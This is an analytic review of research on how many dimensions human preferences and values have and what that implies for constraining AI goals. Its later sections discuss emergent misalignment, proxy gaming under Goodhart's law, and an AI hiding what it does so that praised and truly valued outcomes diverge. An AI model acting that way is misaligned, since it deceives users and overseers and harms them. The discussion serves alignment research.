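In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for directions that people can name. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference vector with a few active features from a longer list, and had a language model label the features. With 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in a typical comparison, they recovered 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Longer lists mostly added redundant features. An earlier workshop abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

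The list grows when researchers add datasets. Across five datasets, Movva and colleagues found 47 features that significantly predicted people's choices. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, while participants in two other datasets disliked them. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their list gives little evidence of how much people care about accuracy.

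A dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers it offers differ in the relevant way. If both answers to every question are secular, nobody can show a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They first had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers to everyday requests, many of them selected to differ on one of Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. In every country, preferences centred on balanced answers, but individuals spread across all four quarters of the map formed by those axes. Each person made only about 14 choices on the two axes together, so chance explains some of that spread.

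Zhang and colleagues then generated sets of four answers from 21 language models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Instructing a model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. They used this instruction to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Most older datasets used the usual method, so an analysis of them could miss even the two axes that political scientists find most easily.

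### Users as mixtures of shared reward functions

To count the dimensions on which people differ, researchers need to know who made each choice. Several teams describe each user as a weighted mixture of K reward functions that all users share:

rᵤ = wᵤ₁φ₁ + wᵤ₂φ₂ + … + wᵤₖφₖ

Each φ scores an answer, and each w is the weight the user gives that score. Suppose φ₁ scores brevity and φ₂ scores warmth. A brief answer scores 2 and 0, and a warm one scores 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values them at 1.6 and 0.6 and will probably choose the brief one. With the weights reversed, the values are 0.4 and 2.4, and the user will probably choose the warm one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several versions of this idea and analyses when differences between users help to identify the shared part.

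Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found diminishing returns beyond six reward functions. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. The method requires different people to judge the same answers, which PRISM's participants rarely did. The researchers therefore added judgements from language models playing the part of users, so the figure of six partly reflects simulated people.

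They also tested 28 real volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons so that their weights could be estimated on functions learned from other simulated users. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. The test did not include answers tailored to a different volunteer, so some of this improvement may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

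Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tried between 2 and 50 reward functions and kept the number that predicted best on held-out data. On PRISM they reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward function. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen answers as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so a model could identify the preferred answer from its punctuation. When they corrected this, the code's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. They add that, according to correspondence with the LoRe team, the bug had affected the published figures.

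Eldagla and colleagues built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. On 200 Community Alignment users, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each, it beat the original reward model by 3 percentage points, whether it had 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 functions. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Personal weights did not help with 60 new users either:

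| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

This null result could mean the method is too weak to find differences between people. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong differences with as little data as PRISM provides. It could still miss weaker ones, or ones the vectors encode differently.

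Other results suggest that some personal dimensions exist. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on Community Alignment by giving each participant personal weights on a few named, subjective features. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on three benchmarks, including PRISM, from a model that estimates how uncertain each user's weights are. It notes that PRISM's users had only 5.7 conversations on average. So the evidence does not establish that people want the same things from AI, but it gives little support to any particular number of personal dimensions above zero.

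The number of functions a model needs also depends on whether its weights can be negative. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs two functions to represent people who like long answers and people who dislike them. The model by Eldagla and colleagues allows them and needs only one. On simulated users, it reached 89.0% accuracy with one function, and LoRe reached 88.8% with two.

### What the vectors already contain

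Eldagla and colleagues built those simulated users' tastes from ten concepts, but accuracy stopped improving at four functions. One likely reason is that the concepts overlap in the language model's vectors. For a similar list of eleven concepts, an index calculated much like n₁ gave an effective dimensionality of 3.5. The vectors for "safety" and "values" pointed in almost the same direction, although people can easily tell a safe answer from one that shares their values.

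Many different directions can also summarise the same choices. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 people into two halves and estimated a shared direction from each. Predictions from the two directions were almost equally accurate, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, but the cosine of the angle between the directions was only 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). It would therefore be a mistake to read any one direction as a value that people hold.

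These models can show how few numbers are enough to describe differences between users, but not how much information it takes to describe what users want, because the language model already encodes what the answers mean. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends having far more shared parameters than personal ones, so that a model can adapt quickly to someone new. With six functions, for instance, LoRe has 6 weights per user, which are meaningless without the 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 shared parameters and the language model's 8 billion parameters.

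### Three viewpoints among 35 people

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 140 moral statements instead of AI answers. They wrote the statements based on Schwartz's 19 values, also drawing on moral foundations theory and Curry's theory of cooperation. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with 8 in each end column and 28 in the middle one, so participants could not give every statement high priority.

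This procedure is called a Q-sort. The analysis correlates people instead of statements: two people correlate highly if they put the statements in a similar order. A factor is then a group of people with a shared viewpoint. Zheng and colleagues chose three factors using parallel analysis and the scree plot:

| Viewpoint | People who define it |
|---|---|
| Empathic protection | 22 |
| Civic decency | 8 |
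| Liberty and accountability | 5 |

Grouping people and grouping values use different information. Suppose Ana gives four statements the scores +2, +1, −1 and −2, and Ben gives them +2, +1, −2 and −1. Their scores correlate at 0.9, mostly because they agree on which two statements belong at the top and which two at the bottom. An analysis of the statements would use only the disagreement about the last two, because Ana and Ben scored the first two the same.

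Unlike ordinary factor analysis, a Q-sort can therefore capture the kind of shared ranking that Schwartz and Cieciuch found across cultural groups. But each viewpoint is an ordering of all 140 statements and may combine many separate concerns, so the three viewpoints should not be counted as three values.

Leaving out any one participant barely changed the three viewpoints. Still, 35 people are enough to find common viewpoints but too few to estimate how common they are or to rule out others. If one person in 50 held a fourth viewpoint, a random sample of 35 would have about a 50% chance of missing it.

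### Forty-one wishes for AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked, before any comparison of answers entered the analysis, how an AI should behave. They sorted the replies, which averaged 40 words, into 51 categories. At least one person requested 41 of these. The most common were:

| Request | Share of participants |
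|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Caution and reflection | 18% |

People made fewer than three requests each on average, so the long list comes from pooling many short ones. They wrote down what came to mind and may also have cared about things they left out. Nineteen of the 41 requests were each made by 12 people or fewer, too few for a factor analysis to link them reliably to anything else.

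The number 41 also depends on the categories. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took most of them from an existing list based on Schwartz's theory, added two about human-like behaviour and relationships, and did not count detailed style preferences. Two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately.

Some categories group together people who disagree. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, while others wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human: 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed views. Many requests came with conditions that a single choice between two answers cannot record, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it.

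## Predicting attitudes and behaviour from broad and narrow values

A broad value score can hide differences between people, just as the category of truthfulness hid differences among people's requests for AI. If a few broad factors captured everything that matters in people's values, narrower scores would not improve predictions of what people believe or do. Researchers test this by comparing how much of the variance in an outcome, such as an opinion or a habit, the broad and narrow scores explain. For a single score, the share of variance explained is the square of its correlation with the outcome, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%.

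A careless comparison of broad and narrow scores favours the narrow ones. Each extra score makes it easier for a model to fit chance patterns in the sample, so replacing a total with its parts never lowers the explained variance in the data used to fit the model. A fair test either checks the predictions on new people or adjusts the explained variance downwards for the number of scores.

### Ten values against nineteen

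In their 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues asked people in all 15 samples whether it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. A model with six of the ten original values explained 14.3% of the variance in their answers. Five of those six had since been divided into narrower values, and the team correctly predicted which part of each would matter. For example, power through resources mattered more than power over people, and personal security mattered more than the security of society. A model with the five narrow values they had picked, plus hedonism, explained 16.5%. Since it also contained six values, the gain did not come from adding predictors.

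Explained variance rose from 13.0% to 15.3% for the belief that same-sex couples should have the same rights as married couples. Schwartz and colleagues describe the two gains as relative increases of about 15% and 18%. Each gain is about two percentage points, and more than 80% of the variance remains unexplained in both cases.

The differences are easier to see in single correlations. Each row below compares how two parts of one original value correlate with the same outcome, among roughly 3,650 people.

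| Original value | Outcome | One part | Another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Wanting a job with a high income | Resources: 0.43 | Control over people: 0.13 |
| Security | Believing that war is sometimes the only solution | Society: 0.21 | Personal: 0.03 |
| Universalism | Wanting the government to reduce income differences | Justice: 0.22 | Tolerance: 0.03 |
| Conformity | Condemning lies told to avoid someone's anger | Following rules: 0.20 | Not upsetting others: 0.02 |
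| Benevolence | Being older | Caring: 0.13 | Dependability: −0.10 |

Take the row on security, and suppose that its two parts correlate with each other at 0.5. Their average would then correlate with the belief about war at

(0.21 + 0.03) / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.14

and explain 1.9% of the variance. A model with both parts as separate predictors would explain 5.2%. Security as a whole would look almost irrelevant to opinions about war, although one half of it has a clear if modest connection.

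Parts of the same value can correlate with another variable in opposite directions. In an Italian sample, older people cared more than younger ones about two parts of universalism, nature (a correlation of 0.26) and justice (0.17), but less about a third, tolerance (−0.13). In an earlier Italian sample recruited in the same way, the correlation between age and the broad universalism score was only 0.09.

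Schwartz and colleagues report that each of the 19 values differs from its neighbours on the circle in its correlations with at least two of 22 outside variables. This standard is easy to meet, because the 21 pairs of neighbours they compared allow 462 comparisons, and even small differences are statistically significant in a large sample. But they chose the comparisons on theoretical grounds, and each of the 21 differences they published went in the predicted direction in at least 13 samples, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

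### From opinions to habits

An opinion about money is close to a value about money. Torres, Schwartz and Nascimento (2016) tried to predict everyday behaviour instead. They recruited 248 military police officers in Brazil, in pairs who had worked together for at least two years. Each officer filled in the questionnaire on the 19 values, then rated how often the colleague had done each of 85 things in the past year, such as avoiding products that harm the environment or doing risky things just for the thrill. Officers later rated themselves on the same list. Combining the two ratings makes the measure depend less on how people like to see themselves.

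The researchers predicted each set of behaviours from the value it was supposed to express and the values in the opposite part of the circle. In 16 of the 19 cases, the matching value contributed at least as much as the opposing ones, and together they explained between 7% and 18% of the variance. (The paper's text gives the number of cases as 17, but its table supports 16.) Valuing humility did not predict humble behaviour. How little officers valued conservation predicted their independent thought and action more strongly than how much they valued self-direction.

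The study shows that most of the narrow values have some connection with behaviour, but it doesn't show that the narrow distinctions are needed, because Torres and colleagues did not put neighbouring values into the same model. Officers who value caring for people close to them behave in more caring ways, but valuing dependability, or benevolence in general, might predict that behaviour equally well.

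Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, came closer to a direct comparison. They gave 236 psychology students in Cardiff the 19-value questionnaire and another that measures six broader values. The table shows how much of the variance in the students' self-reports each questionnaire explained, adjusted for the number of values.

| Outcome | Six values | 19 values |
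|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 6% | 14% |
| Mental health | 3% | 16% |
| Environmentally friendly habits | 8% | 23% |

The 19 values did better each time, but some of their advantage may come from better measurement, since their questionnaire has 57 items against 18 and its scales were mostly more reliable. The result for the environment can be explained more simply by one narrow value. Valuing the protection of nature correlated with environmentally friendly habits at 0.48, which alone explains 23% of the variance. The other two parts of universalism, justice and tolerance, each correlated with those habits at 0.22. A researcher interested only in such habits could ignore the other 18 values.

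### Moral questionnaires and decisions about money

Participants or their colleagues reported all of these outcomes. Researchers in Türkiye added decisions with money at stake. Their 1,099 participants, matched to the population on age and gender, completed the revised questionnaire on six moral foundations and part of Curry's questionnaire on seven types of cooperation. In a public goods game, each participant could keep a sum of money or put any part of it into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a dictator game, the participant decided how much to share with a passive partner. The researchers carried out the decisions of two participants chosen by lot, so the money was real, but any one participant's decisions were unlikely to take effect.

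The cooperation questionnaire predicted these decisions better than the moral foundations did. Its total score correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the pool and at 0.15 with sharing. The total score for the moral foundations correlated at 0.06 with contributions, and no single foundation had a correlation above 0.09 in either game. But across eight outcomes that also included religiosity, politics and reasoning tests, the foundations explained an average of 12% of the variance, compared with 5% for the types of cooperation.

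So the better list depends on what one wants to predict, and neither result is evidence for six or seven moral concerns. A questionnaire about cooperation has an obvious advantage in predicting behaviour in a cooperation game. The two questionnaires also used different answer formats, because the researchers took only the relevance items from Curry's questionnaire and the revised foundations questionnaire has no relevance items.

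The same data allow a better test of broad against narrow scores. As in Ghana, the six foundations were so closely related that the researchers preferred to summarise them with one overall factor. The total score correlated with religiosity at 0.27. Among the separate foundations, proportionality had no significant correlation with religiosity, while the strongest correlation was 0.38. The foundation with the strongest correlation explained about 14% of the variance in religiosity, twice as much as the total score. Averaging all the answers into one score can therefore discard information about what people believe, even when a single factor describes the answers well.

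### Single questions

Personality researchers have taken the comparison down to individual items. They use the term "nuances" for traits narrower than the facets of the standard model, such as the specific habit or feeling that one question describes. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, predicted 53 life outcomes for 6,126 people at each level:

| Predictors | Average variance explained |
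|---|---|
| Five broad domains | 16.6% |
| Facets | 18.0% |
| Individual items | 20.9% |

Using items instead of domains therefore added 4.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what the domains explained. Stewart and colleagues then removed everything each item shared with its domain and facet. The items still predicted the outcomes just as well, so much of the useful information was in what factor analysis assigns to the leftover term. That term also contains measurement error, but random error cannot predict anything in new data. An earlier analysis of ten outcomes, which tested its models on people not used to build them, found a larger gap. The median variance explained was 4.2% for domains, 5.9% for facets and 9.7% for items.

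This is some of the best evidence that a small number of factors leaves out real differences between people. But it concerns personality, and the tests of values described above use nothing narrower than three-item scales. Similar differences could easily exist within those scales. The tradition items, for example, cover both the practices of one's culture and the customs of one's family or religion. A question about religion alone might predict prayer better than the whole scale.

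*Personality nuances and mortality risk* combined four long-running American studies with more than 22,000 participants. Specific items had replicable associations with mortality, but a single item predicted little beyond what its own domain did. All the items together predicted mortality better than the five personality domains.

### When the broad score does better

Defenders of broad factors can reply that broad values are better at predicting broad outcomes. In *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, Lebedeva, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,046 adults in Central Russia and the North Caucasus about creative activities, from embroidery to designing products at work. Openness to change, one of the four quarters of the value circle, correlated with overall creativity at 0.26 in Central Russia and 0.21 in the North Caucasus. No narrow value within it correlated above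 0.18 in Central Russia or 0.15 in the North Caucasus.

Averaging produces this result whenever several values contribute a little. Suppose four narrow values each correlate with creativity at 0.14 and with one another at 0.2. Their average correlates with creativity at

4 × 0.14 / √(4 + 12 × 0.2) = 0.22

which is better than any of the four. Because they are all equally useful here, weighting them separately would add nothing. A broad score can therefore beat each of its parts, but it can beat all of them together only when a sample is too small to estimate their weights well.

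The broad score has less of an advantage when the outcome is more specific. Lebedeva and colleagues found that people who valued having power over others tended to do fewer crafts, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.07 in the two regions, but power had no clear connection with painting and sculpture. People who valued achievement tended to be more creative at work, but achievement had no clear connection with crafts. Someone who knew only the four broad scores would miss some of these differences.

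Broad measures may also predict more consistently across topics. Hanel and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of Inglehart's short measure of materialist and postmaterialist priorities with Schwartz's ten values. Inglehart's measure predicted outcomes such as church attendance and life satisfaction more consistently, although its items were less closely related to one another.

A more serious objection is that narrow scales sometimes predict an outcome well because their items nearly repeat it. The scale for power through resources has items about being rich, so it naturally predicts the belief that getting ahead takes lots of money. Items about caring for nature overlap with questions about environmentally friendly habits in much the same way. Some of these gains may reflect similar wording more than a separate motive. Similar wording can't explain the mortality results, however, because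 death isn't measured by a questionnaire.

The gains also need to hold up in other samples. The Cardiff result comes from 236 students, most of them women, and may be partly specific to them. The differences that Schwartz and colleagues found are more trustworthy because they recur across countries. The tests rule out the claim that a few factors capture everything useful for prediction, but they are compatible with a few factors capturing most of it. In the study of 53 outcomes, five domains achieved about 79% of what the individual items did (16.6 of 20.9 points). But that percentage is an average over the outcomes the researchers chose, so it doesn't reflect narrow traits that matter for outcomes they didn't include.

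### How much behaviour values explain

Values are usually weakly to moderately related to behaviour, according to Lee, Bardi and colleagues in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* They propose that the relation is stronger among people to whom the value matters more. If so, one correlation for a whole sample mixes people whose behaviour closely follows the value with people whose behaviour hardly does.

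Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between values and behaviour. If both measures have a reliability of 0.70, correcting a correlation of 0.30 raises the explained variance from 9% to 18%. More than four-fifths of the variance would still depend on other things, such as habit, money, opportunity and what other people expect. Torres and colleagues suggest that social pressure may explain why self-direction predicted so little among police officers, who can value independence and still have to follow orders. A weak correlation can therefore mean that people aren't free to act on a value that is important to them.

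This limits what researchers can infer from prediction about the number of values. When a model leaves 85% of the variance unexplained, nobody knows how much of that reflects values the questionnaire left out. Small contributions are also hard to detect. Suppose a model explains 10% of the variance in some behaviour, and adding a new value would raise that to 11%. A study of 248 people, the size of the Brazilian one, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the improvement, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 700 people. A researcher with a small sample could easily conclude that the new value adds nothing.

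Like factor analysis, predictive tests cannot detect a value that everyone in a sample holds equally strongly, because such a value cannot explain differences in their behaviour.

### The same value, different acts

Another reason for weak correlations is that people who rate a value equally may have different acts in mind. Psychologists call these acts instantiations of the value. The chapter *Value Instantiations* reports that a value predicts behaviour better when researchers measure acts that people regard as typical of it.

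Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values were relevant. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians but only 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. The value could therefore predict how people dispose of rubbish in Brazil but not in India, even if people in both countries rated it equally.

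Only one other example, making art as an instance of creativity, differed by more than 50 percentage points between countries. Each value had only about 25 to 45 respondents per country, and many of the Indian answers, which were in English, were hard to interpret. People within a country also gave very different examples, so nationality explains only part of the variation.

In a second study, the researchers gave Brazilian and British students a list of acts and asked which value each one promotes. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 acts to the intended value and the British matched 110 of 137, which suggests that people often recognise an example even if it isn't the first to come to mind. But the two groups disagreed sharply about a few acts. For living one's own life and not following the crowd, 83% of the British students chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline,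 which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle from freedom.

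## Does a small number of factors mean a small number of constraints?

A value constraint is a requirement that a goal system must meet for people to find its results acceptable. An optimist about AI risk could argue from the small factor counts to a small number of constraints. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. A few factors summarise people's answers about what matters to them, and what the factors leave out is mostly noise.
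2. Values on the same factor go together, so a goal system that gets one of them right will probably get the others right.
3. The number of independent constraints is therefore close to the number of factors.
4. Each independent constraint rules out most of the goals that AI training might produce, so the share of acceptable goals shrinks rapidly with each further constraint.
5. Since there are only a few constraints, acceptable goals are much more common than a long list of values suggests.

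The first premise is doubtful because narrow values and single items predict things that broad factors miss, which they could not do if they added only noise. Even if the premise were true, the step from factors to constraints would need its own support.

### How much depends on the number

Suppose a tenth of all candidate goals meet any given constraint. If two constraints are independent, 1% of candidates meet both. With 19 independent constraints, one for each of Schwartz's narrower values, the share falls to one in 10¹⁹. But if the 19 overlap completely, so that a candidate meets either all of them or none, the share is still 10%.

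The truth is probably somewhere in between. The effective number of constraints is the number of independent constraints that would leave the same share of candidates. If P is the share that meets every constraint, then

effective number = log P / log 0.1

This gives 2 if 1% of candidates pass and 4 if 0.01% do.

The figure of a tenth is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 90% of candidates met each constraint, 19 independent constraints would still leave 0.9¹⁹ = 14% of candidates. A long list of constraints is therefore alarming only if training often fails to meet individual constraints.

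### Ten features or a thousand

Gunnar_Zarncke made a related argument in a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. According to the post, AI can learn human values only because evolution routed human motivation through a few channels, which let small genetic changes alter behaviour. The post is about how many examples an AI needs, not how many constraints its goals must meet, but both arguments rely on values having few dimensions.

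Zarncke uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. The formula assumes that an expert's goal is a weighted sum of k features. To do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, it is enough to watch m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the tolerated loss (0.1 in the post), δ is the tolerated chance of failure (0.05), and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With ten features and a horizon of about ten steps (γ = 0.9), the formula gives 20/0.0001 × ln 400, or about 1.2 million demonstrations.

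| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless if it took at least 20 billion samples, and that having few dimensions cuts the number by a factor of about 200. But the formula gives a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary one, so an AI might need far fewer. The horizon matters almost as much as the number of features, since extending it from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the requirement by 100. Zarncke expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

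A more basic problem is that k in the formula counts every feature in one expert's goal, including features that all the other experts share, which a factor analysis would miss because they don't vary between people. The formula also assumes that the learner can already recognise every feature, so it covers only how hard it is to learn the weights.

Zarncke also proposes asking for comparisons between value-related options and measuring how quickly predictions improve. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off after roughly 150 comparisons. Some of the data on AI answers already come close to such a test. Personal weights did not improve Eldagla and colleagues' predictions for new users, but this does not mean that those users had no values. The model had already learned from other users what most people like, so the test measured only what was left to learn about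 each individual. Similarly, if improvement leveled off at 150 comparisons, researchers would learn something about that remainder, but not how many values lie behind the choices.

### Values that everyone shares

Imagine a questionnaire with 50 items. Everyone gives the highest rating to 40 of them, which cover things like not being tortured and having enough to eat, but opinions differ on the other ten. The 40 shared items drop out of the factor analysis because their ratings don't vary, and the other ten form two factors. Yet every respondent would find an AI unacceptable if it violated any one of the 40.

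Real agreement is rarely this complete, but most cultural groups rank values in a similar order, and players of the Moral Machine shared several strong preferences. Questionnaire designers also have little reason to include an item that everyone would endorse, since it can't distinguish between respondents.

Factor analysis may even focus on the less dangerous part of the problem. Societies already live with a range of outcomes where people disagree about tradition or novelty. An AI could fall anywhere within that range without causing a disaster, but there is no such range for torture.

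One commenter on Zarncke's post proposes a thought experiment that avoids part of this objection. It applies principal component analysis to people's judgments of how good possible actions are. A value that everyone shares could still appear in the results, because actions differ in whether they violate it. The commenter expects fewer than ten components to explain most of the variance, perhaps 95%.

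That could be true and still leave out most of the constraints, because a value that few actions threaten adds little variance. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an action helps a friend, are each present in half of all actions. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose there are also 100 prohibitions, and one action in 1,000 violates each. Each prohibition has a variance of about 0.001. If all the features are independent, ten components explain

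2.5 / (2.5 + 0.1) = 96%

of the variance and miss every one of the 100 prohibitions. The analysis would be an accurate summary of ordinary actions, but a powerful AI might have access to many actions that are not ordinary.

An optimist can reply that shared values are the best documented. Laws, novels, religious texts and news reports are full of the idea that killing and torture are wrong, so an AI trained on human writing has more evidence about these values than about anyone's taste for novelty. If candidates have a 99% chance of meeting each of the 40 shared constraints, and the chances are independent, 67% of candidates meet them all (0.99⁴⁰). If the chance is 90%, only 1.5% do.

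This reply is strong for what an AI knows but weaker for the goals people write down for it, since they may leave out what seems too obvious to mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because this included his food. A modern language model would know that Midas needed to eat, but whether it would act on that knowledge depends on the goals that training gave it, not on how much documentation exists.

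### Correlations among goals

The second premise extends a finding about people to the goals that AI training might produce. Survey researchers find that people who value one thing tend to value another. The optimist needs goals that meet one constraint to tend to meet the others too.

Correlations between human values carry over to an AI model if their causes do. Suppose honesty and kindness go together in people because parents who teach one usually teach the other. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up both, because the people it learns from tend to have both. But if developers then reward the model for answers that users find pleasant, without checking the facts, they encourage kindness and neglect honesty, which could produce a combination that is rare among people. The correlations vary even among people, and in some countries one of Schwartz's two axes nearly disappears.

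The best evidence for the optimist comes from language models. The commenter who expects fewer than ten components points to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained into a narrow bad habit, such as writing bad code, also starts to give false medical advice and express support for Hitler. Researchers can often control this behaviour through one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. This suggests that a failure on one constraint tends to come with failures on others, and the commenter suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way. The evidence concerns the right population, because it comes from trained models instead of survey respondents. It also fits the finding that one language model represented "safety" and "values" in nearly the same direction.

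But the effective number of constraints stays low only if the overlap is very strong. Suppose a tenth of candidates have broadly human-like goals, and those goals independently meet each of 19 constraints with the probability in the first column below. The other candidates meet each constraint just often enough that a tenth of all candidates meet it.

| Chance that human-like goals meet a constraint | Correlation between constraints | Candidates that meet all 19 | Effective number of constraints |
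|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 3.8% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.00002% | 6.7 |

In every row, the 19 constraints have exactly one factor, which both the Kaiser rule and the scree plot would find. Yet the share of acceptable goals falls from 8.3% to about one in five million across the rows. So even a factor analysis of AI goals would not give the number of constraints. Factors describe how constraints vary together, but the effective number of constraints also depends on how often goals that are right in general are wrong on a particular point.

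The table also weakens the pessimist's case. In the last row, the constraints correlate at only 0.20, but the effective number of constraints is 6.7 rather than 19. A moderate tendency for constraints to be met together makes acceptable goals far more common than they would be if the constraints were fully independent.

### One coordinate, many bits

Even if two numbers place a person on the value circle, they may not describe the person's values. Another commenter on Zarncke's post makes this point about language models. A model may have a single internal direction for "elephant", and a number along it may indicate how strongly elephants feature in the current text. An alien who had never heard of elephants could not learn what they are from that number, which is informative only to a system that already has the concept. Similarly, a direction for goodness measures how strongly the model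 represents something as good, but the model's concept of goodness is contained in everything connected to that direction.

The number of factors is separate from the length of their description, which is roughly the number of bits needed to explain them to a system that lacks those concepts. "How well is this child doing?" can be answered with one number, but choosing that number requires knowing about health, play, friendship, fear and much else. Two factors like this could contain many constraints, because an AI could misunderstand either one in many ways.

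Zarncke replies that the description of each dimension may be long, but not arbitrarily long. The first commenter suggests an upper limit of 8 gigabytes, the size of a model with 8 billion parameters stored at one byte each, because such a model holds a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it stores. Human values also have to fit inside a brain that uses its capacity for other things.

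Others have looked for a tighter limit in the genome. A reader discussing *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises the argument that the genome is too small to contain more than tens or hundreds of value generators, each about as complex as a rough face detector. These generators are only what people are born with, and adult values also depend on experience. The commenter with the elephant example argues that a simple reward system can train a brain to hold complicated values, because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated data. A small genome therefore limits the complexity of the learning process more than the complexity of the resulting values.

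Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a safe goal would need. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed goal defined over outcomes, and they call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. Under their assumptions, a goal that stays above the threshold must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what people really want. D measures how far the threshold lies above the results of maximising a random goal. The p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If a random goal scores about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits. The division by p reflects the fact that most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable,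 so the goal has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues think the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, each of which could take terabytes to describe.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Low-dimensional values would violate this assumption, because an agent that learned the few relevant features could judge outcomes it had never seen. The theorem therefore does not refute the optimist if values have only a few dimensions. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the required information could stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument holds for small groups of near-identical outcomes. But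 a group as broad as "everyone is safe and free" contains so many different outcomes that at least one would usually be attainable, and the bound on the required information would then be small.

The strongest reply to the elephant example is that language models already learn the content behind each axis from human writing, so developers may need only enough information to point at a concept the model has. Choosing among a million concepts takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But it is hard to point at the right one, because "what people value" and "what people would praise if they saw it" agree on almost every ordinary example and differ when a system can hide what it does.

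### When correlated values come apart

A correlation describes the situations in which it was measured. Wealth and health go together across countries, but a government that maximised only wealth could raise it by making people work until they were ill. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the point to AI, stating that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference set of cases does not establish that the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the target.

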